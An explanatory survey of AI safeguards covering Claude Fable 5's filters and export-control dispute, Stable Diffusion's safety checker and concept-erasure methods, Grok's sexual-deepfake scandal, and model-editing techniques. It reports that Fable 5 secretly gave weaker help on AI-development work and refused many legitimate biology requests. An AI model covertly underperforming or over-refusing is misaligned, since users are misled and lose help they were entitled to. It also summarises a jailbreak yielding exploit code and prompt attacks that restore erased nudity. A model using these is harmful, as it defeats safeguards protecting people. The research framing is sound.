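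Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as apparent attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and notified the user. Developers using the API got a refusal instead, unless they had enabled this fallback.

Falling back to a weaker model makes a false positive less disruptive, because a student whose homework question sets off the biology filter still gets an answer from a good model. This works only if the weaker model is unable to give the dangerous answer or refuses to, so it needs safeguards of its own.

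At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would catch harmless requests and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 percent for Constitutional Classifiers, because a session can include many exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 0.05 percent chance of triggering a filter, a session of 100 exchanges would have a 4.9 percent chance of triggering one at least once.

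Outside evaluators triggered the filters more often. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its tests, Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on about 8 percent of tasks. Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests long computer tasks. Vals AI found refusal rates of nearly 100 percent on biology and cybersecurity questions. These tests contain more science than ordinary conversations do, so they don't disprove Anthropic's figure for average use, but they show that a biologist could use little of Fable 5's ability.

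The filters also made Fable 5's ability hard to measure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, so that score combines the results of two models. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, Fable 5 scored 55.56 percent, which reflects the filter as much as the model.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

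Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". A different measure drew stronger criticism, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had disclosed in the 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, without notifying users.

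Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Critics objected more to the secrecy than to the number of cases. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models for his work this way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase its power without slowing the technology.

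On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible. It kept the restriction and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

A hidden safeguard is more troublesome than a visible one, even if both affect the same requests. A researcher who is refused can object or use another model, but one who receives a deliberately weakened answer may take it for the best available and may build an experiment on it. Nobody outside the company can count a hidden filter's false positives, because users don't know when to complain.

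### The export-control order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

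The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Officials who spoke to the press feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald. A letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) identifies the legal authority as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

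An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies the company as Amazon and says it claimed to have found a way around Fable 5's guardrails. A senior official quoted by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, said Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's position was that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

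Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that a demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if recalling a model over such a finding became the general standard, it would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

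Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

If these self-reported tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But the tests don't address the officials' complaint about how Anthropic reacted, or show whether the same weakness could have led to something more serious. A government would want to know about that risk before deciding to wait for proof of harm.

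Export controls were an awkward tool for the purpose. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that they were designed for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Fable 5's weights stayed in the United States while people elsewhere used the model over the internet, and it isn't clear what counts as an export then. The order was about foreigners, but it also cut off American users.

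### A stricter classifier and a larger safety margin

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked closely with Anthropic over two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure is self-reported, and it covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

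The tradeoff was more false positives in everyday coding and debugging. Security work is especially hard to filter because a company looking for flaws in its own software asks much the same questions as an attacker.

Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. Someone who gets slightly past the filter should reach only the harmless material in the margin. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says that all jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor ones that reached only the margin.

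On this view, Amazon's finding showed that the margin worked as intended. But to outsiders, a breach of the margin looks like any other failure of the filter, because in both cases the model answers a request it should have passed to Opus 4.8. A larger margin will therefore produce more reports of bypasses that don't matter, and governments and customers will need a way to identify the ones that do.

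Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, in a draft it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique

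By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. Independent testing is still needed under the draft, because the result depends on who runs the comparison.

### The August update to the biology filter

Fable 5's biology filter had been the broadest. At launch it sent almost every biology question to the weaker model, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic made it this broad because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and because a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

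On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the filter with a more precise one. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent.

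Health and classroom questions benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, because the same knowledge can be used to develop medicines or weapons. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. For that work, it plans to give vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions, so the decision to allow a request would depend partly on who makes it as well as on its content.

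Other models now also use the probe and the second check. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a probe reads Opus 5's activations on every request and escalates anything it flags. Opus 5 hands cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does.

The 85 percent figure measures only how much less the biology filter interferes. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no rate of missed cases. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from greater accuracy and how much from leniency.

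## Stable Diffusion: a removable image filter and erased concepts

Anthropic could replace Fable 5's biology filter for everyone at once because users never receive the model. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022, is an open-weight model. It came with an output filter called the safety checker, but whoever runs the model can choose not to run the filter.

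### How the safety checker works

The developers did not document the filter, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its design from the code. Once the model has finished a picture, the software goes through three steps:

1. It uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI, to turn the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. CLIP gives similar embeddings to a picture and a caption that describes it.
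2. It compares the picture's embedding with the stored embeddings of 17 banned concepts, which CLIP computed from words or phrases.
3. If the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, it blacks out the picture.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, e for the picture and v for the concept:

similarity = (e · v) / (‖e‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

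Three further embeddings represent depictions of children. If a picture is close to one of them, the filter lowers the thresholds for all 17 banned concepts. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.20, lowered to 0.18, the filter would block a picture with a similarity of 0.19 to a banned concept only if the picture also seemed to show a child.

### What the filter missed

The release included the embeddings of the banned concepts but not the words they encoded. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users explicit language and images. The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and found close matches for the other two; all 17 concerned sex or nudity.

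The filter therefore did not check for violence or gore, even in pictures of children. It used lower thresholds for those pictures, but only for the sexual concepts. An app developer who relied on the filter would have needed a second one for violence, but no documentation said so.

Even some sexual images passed the filter, in one example about half the time. The filter summarises each whole picture in a single embedding, so Rando and colleagues suggest dividing pictures into parts and checking each one.

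The filter also blocked harmless images. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they asked for Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happens to place pictures of Trump close to one of the banned concepts. These were individual examples, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how common each kind is.

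### Why the filter depends on the user

Stable Diffusion's safety checker filters images after they are generated, so the generator works just as well without it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) notes that the filter is easy to disable because the code and weights are public. A school might keep it to protect pupils from unwanted nudity, but someone who wants explicit pictures has no reason to keep it.

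For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and trained a new model, which took 150,000 hours of processing on graphics chips. Gandikota and colleagues compared it with version 1.4 on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The retraining only about halved the number, and users complained that image quality had suffered.

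### Training a model away from a concept

Gandikota and colleagues proposed changing the weights of the finished model instead. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept, not a forget set of images. This is useful for concepts like nudity, which the model may have learned from a large and unknown part of its training data.

ESD trains a copy of the model so that, when the prompt names the banned concept, its estimate of the noise to subtract at each step matches

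ε(x,t) − η[ε(x,c,t) − ε(x,t)]

Here x is the partly finished picture, t is the step in the process, and c is the banned concept. The original model, with its weights frozen, provides both estimates, ε(x,t) without a prompt and ε(x,c,t) with c as the prompt. The constant η sets the strength of the erasure.

The difference in square brackets is what the prompt contributes to the estimate, and it normally moves the picture towards c. ESD reverses its sign, so the same prompt moves the picture away from c.

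Suppose the original model predicts 0.3 for one number in the estimate without a prompt, and 0.5 with the prompt "French horn". The prompt contributes 0.2, so with η at 1 the copy learns to predict 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Image generators usually multiply the prompt's contribution, for instance by 7.5. The original model would then use 0.3 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the copy would use 0.3 − 7.5 × 0.2 = −1.2, provided the copy's estimate without a prompt has not changed.

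In terms of probabilities, ESD aims for

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

where P(x) is the original model's probability of producing picture x, and P(c|x) is the probability that x shows c. With η at 1, a picture that has a 1 percent chance of showing a French horn gains a factor of 90 over one with a 90 percent chance. With η at 2, it gains a factor of 8,100.

The choice of layers to train determines how widely the erasure applies. Training only the cross-attention layers, which bring the prompt into the computation, erases Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him. Training the other layers affects pictures whatever the prompt says. This suits nudity, which can appear without being requested, but using it to erase Van Gogh's style also removes features of that style from pictures in other artists' styles.

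### Tests on nudity, artists and objects

On the I2P prompts, ESD reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts by 83 percent, from 796 to 134. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the reduction to 92 percent but did more damage to pictures of ordinary objects. A classifier's accuracy on those pictures fell by 34 percent, compared with 7 percent when η was 1.

In a test of erasing artistic styles, 13 people looked at five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a sixth picture was by the same person. Pictures from the unedited model averaged 3.21, slightly more than real works by a similar artist, at 3.16. After erasure the average was 1.12, well below the score for the similar artist, so erasure seems to have moved pictures away from the whole genre and not just from one artist's style, although the study was small. Erasing a style this way also affected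 other artists' styles less than two rival methods did.

The researchers also erased ten kinds of object, each from a separate copy of the model. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested object in the pictures.

| Erased object | Erased object, before | Erased object, after | Other nine objects, before | Other nine objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 75.8% | 49.4% |
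| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 77.4% | 51.5% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% | 5.8% | 76.1% | 65.6% |
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 78.7% | 71.6% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% |

Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly but spoiled many pictures of unrelated things. Erasing churches did less harm, but it often removed the crosses and left the buildings.

### Protecting neighbouring concepts

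*CRCE* (2025) attributes part of this problem to ESD's training target, which takes no account of concepts related to the erased one. Newer methods restrict the weight changes so that they leave a retain set alone. If a layer multiplies a concept's embedding k by its weights W, a change Δ has no effect on that concept as long as Δk = 0, because then

(W + Δ)k = Wk

*SPEED* (2025) uses this principle to calculate the new weights directly and reports erasing 100 concepts in five seconds. *HOSE* (2026) applies a similar restriction separately to each layer.

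The equation protects only the concepts in the retain set and combinations of them. It also limits what a method can erase, because if a banned concept's embedding is almost a mixture of retained ones, any change that preserves the retained concepts will barely affect the banned one.

### Hypernetworks that erase one prompt at a time

ESD and *SPEED* apply the same altered weights to every request. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs weight changes for the image model. Researchers have also used hypernetworks to edit facts in language models.

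When a user enters a prompt, CLIP turns it into an embedding, and the hypernetwork uses the embedding to compute a change to the model's weights. For a banned concept, the change makes the model generate a substitute, such as a clothed person instead of a naked one or an unknown man instead of a celebrity. For other prompts, the change should be close to zero. The changes use a compact form called LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights. In the simplest case, changing a 768-by-768 layer this way takes 1,536 new numbers instead of 589,824.

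The hypernetwork learns to imitate the course of ordinary training. Let H(c,s) be the change it outputs for concept c after s imagined training steps. Wójcik and colleagues train it so that

H(c,s+1) − H(c,s) ≈ −r∇L

where L is the error on the erasure task, ∇L shows how that error responds to each weight, and r is the step size. They therefore don't have to produce a finished erasure for each concept first. A second penalty keeps the output near zero for retained concepts.

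On the I2P prompts, UnHype reduced the number of exposed body parts a detector found from 743 to 8. The stronger of two versions of ESD reduced it to 123. In another test, one hypernetwork erased 100 celebrities. A face detector then recognised them in 0.46 percent of pictures, but still recognised 100 other public figures in 86.35 percent.

Closely related concepts were harder to separate. After the researchers erased golden retrievers and Labradors, a classifier recognised every pug and German shepherd but only 16 percent of Chesapeake Bay retrievers. The nudity eraser also altered some pictures of nude-coloured lipstick, naked mole rats and medical illustrations.

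Training took 148 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 41 minutes for ESD, although a single run can cover many concepts. Generating an image took 5.8 percent longer than with the unedited model.

UnHype leaves the original weights unchanged, so someone who downloads the image model and the hypernetwork could run the model without the hypernetwork, just as they could run it without the safety checker. UnHype therefore benefits a hosted service more than an open release.

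In *HyperErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork on 14 concepts that they had first erased one at a time with a LoRA version of ESD. The detector found 621 exposed body parts with the unedited model, 357 with the separate nudity erasure and 359 with the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork was about as effective as the separate erasure, but both were much weaker than ESD had been in the earlier tests.

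When Sun and colleagues trained the hypernetwork to erase nudity first and then the other 13 concepts in turn, the later training undid the first erasure, and the count rose to 666, higher than the unedited model's. Applying ordinary ESD in sequence gave a count of zero, but only because the model could then draw almost nothing.

Neither team tested whether its hypernetwork can erase a completely new concept on request. The tests cover concepts from training and, for UnHype, close synonyms.

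### How often erased nudity came back

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not circumvent ESD even with access to the weights, but later evaluations contradict this. Wójcik and colleagues report how often models produced nudity in response to 95 prompts, first as written and then under two automated attacks that search for prompts that make the nudity return. Their figures for the older methods come from an earlier paper.

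| Model | Without an attack | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 74.73% | 90.27% | 90.52% |
| ESD | 3.15% | 43.15% | 35.79% |
| UCE | 20.00% | 70.52% | 35.78% |
| MACE | 6.31% | 41.93% | 5.26% |
| STEREO | 1.05% | 4.21% | 2.10% |
| UnHype | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.05% |

ESD seemed to erase nudity almost completely on ordinary prompts, but the first attack recovered it in more than two-fifths of cases. The weights evidently still encoded the concept, so ESD had largely suppressed it rather than removed it. MACE resisted one attack much better than the other, so resisting one attack is weak evidence that a method will resist another.

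STEREO did better because it anticipates attacks. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) describes it as searching for adversarial prompts and then training the model with them. UnHype's zero is encouraging, but with only 95 prompts it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The attacks also left the hypernetwork in place, and a user with the files could remove it.

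### Grok's restrictions in January 2026

Users of a hosted image generator can't remove its safeguards, but the company decides whether it has any. In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok publicly posted the resulting images, which included celebrities, private individuals and children.

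Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images that Grok generated and spread on X at 23,000 or more.

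X first responded on 8 January by limiting the image tools to paying users. The British government and the European Commission considered this inadequate. Emma Pickering of the charity Refuge said X had placed the abuse "behind a paywall" (Los Angeles Times, *Elon Musk’s Grok bot restricts sexual image generation after global outcry*, 2026).

On 14 January, X announced broader restrictions. Nairametrics' *Elon Musk's Grok AI blocks sexualised edits of real people* (2026) quotes X's statement that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X also blocked all users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where such images are illegal. It did not name those countries.

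X referred only to "technological measures", which could mean filters on prompts, filters on pictures or a retrained model. But the country restrictions probably work outside the model's weights, since the same model can serve users everywhere while the surrounding software checks their location. So xAI could lift them as quickly as it imposed them.

Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images privately on request until that Wednesday. By Thursday this seemed to have stopped in at least some places, according to the Sunday Times' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation in June found Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. Hosting is a separate failure from generating, because blocking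 new images does not remove those already online.

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and authorities in California, Britain, France and Italy opened investigations. Ofcom, the British media regulator, continued its inquiry after the January changes. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of its revenue or ask a court to have X blocked in Britain. The European Commission ordered X to keep all its documents on Grok and warned that it would use its full powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, if the changes proved ineffective.

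The courts may have to decide how to divide responsibility between the user and the company. In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that later that month the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. Such an order would leave the company less freedom to decide when its filters apply.

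An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle argues that the Digital Services Act's existing rules on systemic risks should already have helped prevent the scandal, and she sees the Commission's investigation as a test of whether it can enforce those rules.

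## MEND: a second network that edits a model's weights

The hypernetworks that erase concepts from image generators have an older counterpart that corrects individual answers from language models. A language model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, so some of its answers go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that may still favour Theresa May over Boris Johnson when asked for Britain's prime minister.

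An edit should make the model answer "Boris Johnson" to both "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and "Who is the UK PM?", without changing its answer to "What sports team does Messi play for?". Mitchell and colleagues' method, Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition (MEND), trains an editor network to compute such an edit from a single question and its new answer.

### Why fine-tuning on one example falls short

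The obvious alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the question x and its new answer y until the model gives that answer. Each step reduces the loss, −log p(y|x), which is large when the new answer has a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows which way to change each weight.

For a linear layer, which multiplies its input u by the weights W, the gradient for one token has a simple form:

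∇L = δuᵀ

Here δ lists how strongly the loss responds to each of the layer's outputs. The outer product δuᵀ is a table that multiplies every number in δ by every number in u. A training step subtracts αδuᵀ from W, where α is the step size. If another question has the input v at the same layer, the step changes that layer's output by

−αδ(u · v)

The size of the change therefore depends on how much the two inputs overlap, not on whether the questions mean the same thing. The table gives an invented example with three numbers per input.

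| Question | Input to the layer | Overlap with u = (2, 1, 0) | Overlap with ũ = (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| Who is the UK PM? | (0, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Who is the president of Mexico? | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on the first question would change the output for the Mexican question four times as much as the output for the paraphrase. Replacing u with ũ would change the outputs for both British questions equally and not change the output for the Mexican question. MEND learns to make such replacements.

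Real models have many layers, and fine-tuning takes several steps, but experiments show the same weakness. Mitchell and colleagues tried to make GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights, continue a passage with ten chosen tokens. Fine-tuning succeeded in 55 percent of tests, some of which used shortened versions of the passage. Adding a penalty for changing unrelated outputs reduced the side effects but cut success to 40 percent. Each edit with the penalty also requires access to the training examples.

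### From gradient to edit

MEND starts from the gradient that fine-tuning would use and refines it in four steps:

1. The software runs the question and the new answer through the model and stores u, the input to each editable layer, for every token.
2. It computes δ for the same layers and tokens.
3. The editor network turns each pair (δ, u) into a new pair (δ̃, ũ).
4. The software changes each layer's weights by −αδ̃ũᵀ for every token. MEND learns a separate α for each layer.

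Working with δ and u instead of the full gradient makes the method practical. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and its gradient has one number for each weight. Together, δ and u have only 8,192 numbers. Even a linear editor that took in the full gradient and produced δ̃ and ũ would need about 137 billion weights for this one layer.

The editor is a small network with one hidden layer. At first it passes δ and u through without transforming them, so training begins with something close to ordinary fine-tuning and improves on it. When Mitchell and colleagues started the editor from random weights instead, its success rate on the small text model distilGPT-2 fell from 86 to 27 percent.

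### Training the editor network

Each training example contains a question with its new answer, a paraphrase x′ with the answer y′, and an unrelated input z. The software makes a trial edit, which turns the weights W into W̃, and measures

L = −c log p_W̃(y′|x′) + KL(p_W(·|z) ‖ p_W̃(·|z))

The first term is small if the edited model gives the new answer to the paraphrase. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the edit has shifted the model's probabilities on the unrelated input:

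KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

It is zero if the probabilities before the edit (p) and after it (q) are the same. The constant c, which Mitchell and colleagues set to 0.1, balances the two aims.

If an edit raises the probability of the new answer from 1 to 90 percent, the first term falls by 0.45. If it also lowers the probability of the right answer to an unrelated question with only two possible answers from 90 to 60 percent, the KL term rises by 0.23. The total still falls, so training favours this edit over no edit, but it favours an edit without the side effect even more.

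Training adjusts only the editor, and the language model stays the same until someone applies an edit. Training took less than a day on one graphics card, even for a model with more than ten billion weights. The new answers in the training examples only have to be plausible, such as Addis Ababa for the birthplace of the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, because the editor is supposed to learn how to change an answer, whatever the answer is.

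### What MEND achieved and where edits spread too far

Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on questions, fact-checking and text continuation. They measured success as accuracy on the edited input and its variants.

| Model | Weights | Task | Fine-tuning | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2 | 82 million | Continuing text | 29% | 86% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | Checking facts | 76% | over 99% |
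| BART-base | 139 million | Answering questions | 96% | 98% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | Continuing text | 55% | 81% |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | Answering questions | 58% | 88% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Continuing text | 80% | 88% |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | Answering questions | 87% | 89% |

MEND's advantage over fine-tuning varied widely, and on T5-XXL it was only two percentage points. On GPT-J, MEND also did less damage to the model's predictions on other text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 0.031 with MEND and 0.125 with fine-tuning. An earlier editor network, KnowledgeEditor, succeeded in at most 4 percent of tests on the four largest models.

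Some edits changed answers they should not have. After Mitchell and colleagues edited a T5 model to say that Opel makes the Astra, it still matched the Mustang with Ford and the Model S with Tesla, but it now attributed the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf to Opel. In another test, correcting the model's answer about who is president of Mexico made it give the same name for the vice president.

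Mitchell and colleagues trace these errors to the unrelated inputs used in training. A randomly chosen question is rarely close to the edited one, so the editor gets little training in telling neighbouring facts apart. Using questions closer to the edited one might reduce the errors.

MEND also works less well with many edits at once, because it computes a change for each and adds them up. On BART-base, its success rate fell from 98 percent for a single edit to 67 percent for 125 simultaneous edits.

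### Thousands of edits at once

ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023) compute the change without an editor trained on example edits. Their developers ran experiments on a model's activations to find where it recalls a fact, and concluded that the middle layers matter most, at the last token of the subject's name. Both methods treat a linear layer there as a memory that returns a value for each key, and calculate new weights that return a different value for the subject's key. ROME makes one edit at a time, and MEMIT makes many together, but every edit requires its own matrix calculations. Later research questioned whether finding where a model recalls a fact identifies the best layer to edit.

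Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, combined the idea of keys and values with MEND's editor. Their method, MALMEN, replaces the simple sum with a calculation that takes all the edits into account. Let the columns of U be the layer's inputs and the columns of D the output changes that the editor proposes for them. MALMEN looks for the single weight change S that minimises

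‖SU − D‖² + λ‖S‖²

The first part is the error across all the edits, and the second prevents unnecessarily large changes. The solution is

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

In an invented example, a layer has two inputs and one output. One edit should raise the output by 1 for the input (1, 0), and another should lower it by 1 for (1, 1). On their own, the weight changes (1, 0) and (−0.5, −0.5) would make the first and second edits respectively. Their sum, (0.5, −0.5), raises the first output by only 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. With λ close to zero, MALMEN would find (1, −2), which makes both edits exactly.

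Tan and colleagues tested both methods with 512 edits to the small model GPT-2. Adding up the changes succeeded on 52.2 percent of the edited questions, while the new calculation succeeded on 99.7 percent. With 8,192 edits to GPT-J, MALMEN succeeded on 99.7 percent of the edited questions and 92.8 percent of their rephrasings.

Making 16,384 edits to GPT-J took 12.25 hours, including the editor's training, compared with 33.75 hours for MEMIT. Training an editor can therefore save time if a developer has thousands of corrections ready at once.

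### Edits that come one after another

Corrections usually arrive over months or years, but the editors in MEND and MALMEN learn from the gradients of one fixed set of weights. Every edit changes those weights, so the editor gradually ends up working on a model it was not trained for. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such editors tend to fail after around 100 successive edits.

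Their method, RLEdit, trains the editor on whole sequences of edits. It borrows from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and maximises

J = −Σ_t γᵗ [L_t + Σ_i μ^(t−i) L_i + η‖Δ_t‖²]

L_t is a loss like MEND's for the current edit. The inner sum repeats that loss for the last few edits, so the editor loses reward if a new change undoes an old one. The factor μ gives older edits less weight. The final term penalises large weight changes Δ_t, and γ sets how much later steps count. Training updates the editor only after a complete sequence, when it has worked with many different states of the model.

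Li and colleagues then made 8,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, in 400 batches of 20. The methods they compared included AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT that restricts its weight changes to protect existing knowledge. The times include any preparation, such as training an editor.

| Method | Edited questions | Rephrasings | Unrelated questions | Time per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
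| ROME | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2.6 seconds |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 6.1 seconds |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8% | 81.5% | 29.1% | 6.2 seconds |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0 second |
| MALMEN | 9.9% | 9.0% | 2.1% | 2.3 seconds |
| RLEdit | 89.4% | 87.3% | 44.8% | 0.2 seconds |

Models edited with MEND or MEMIT failed to learn the new facts and also scored about zero on unrelated questions, which means they could hardly answer anything. Retraining MEND's editor for each new round of edits did not raise its score above zero. This suggests that an outdated editor was only part of the problem and that damage from the edits had accumulated in the model itself.

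The results also depended on the model. On Mistral-7B, RLEdit scored 71.1 percent on the edited questions, ordinary fine-tuning scored 32.8 percent, and every other method in the table scored zero.

Repeated editing can damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B six general language and knowledge tests during a run of 3,000 edits. With the older methods, scores fell as the edits accumulated, and some models collapsed completely. RLEdit kept scores close to the original model's.

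### The consequences of an edited fact

A new prime minister also changes the answer to "What year was the prime minister of the UK born?". MEND learns from paraphrases, so its training doesn't reward getting this right. Tan and colleagues found a similar gap in MALMEN. An editor given "What is the capital of France?" with the answer "Paris" still failed on "Of what country is Paris the capital?".

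Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, replaced the paraphrases in MEND's training with questions about a fact's consequences. They tested the result on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. When the answer appeared word for word in the new fact, the model answered 64.5 percent of questions correctly after editing with MEND and 75.7 percent after editing with PropMEND. When the answer required an additional step, the unedited model scored 9.2 percent, MEND 8.2 percent, MEMIT 12.7 percent and PropMEND 22.4 percent.

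Many of these questions concerned obscure people and places. A model that doesn't know who Keir Starmer's siblings are can't name the prime minister's siblings, however good the edit. The researchers therefore wrote a second test about invented people and companies with links to well-known things. For example, given the fact that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, the model must name the currency of the country where he was born. They used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a slightly larger model, and compared editing with putting the new fact in the prompt.

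| Questions about | MEND | PropMEND | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities and relations from the editor's training | 12.3% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| New entities | 9.9% | 34.7% | 59.4% |
| New relations | 11.1% | 33.3% | 58.6% |
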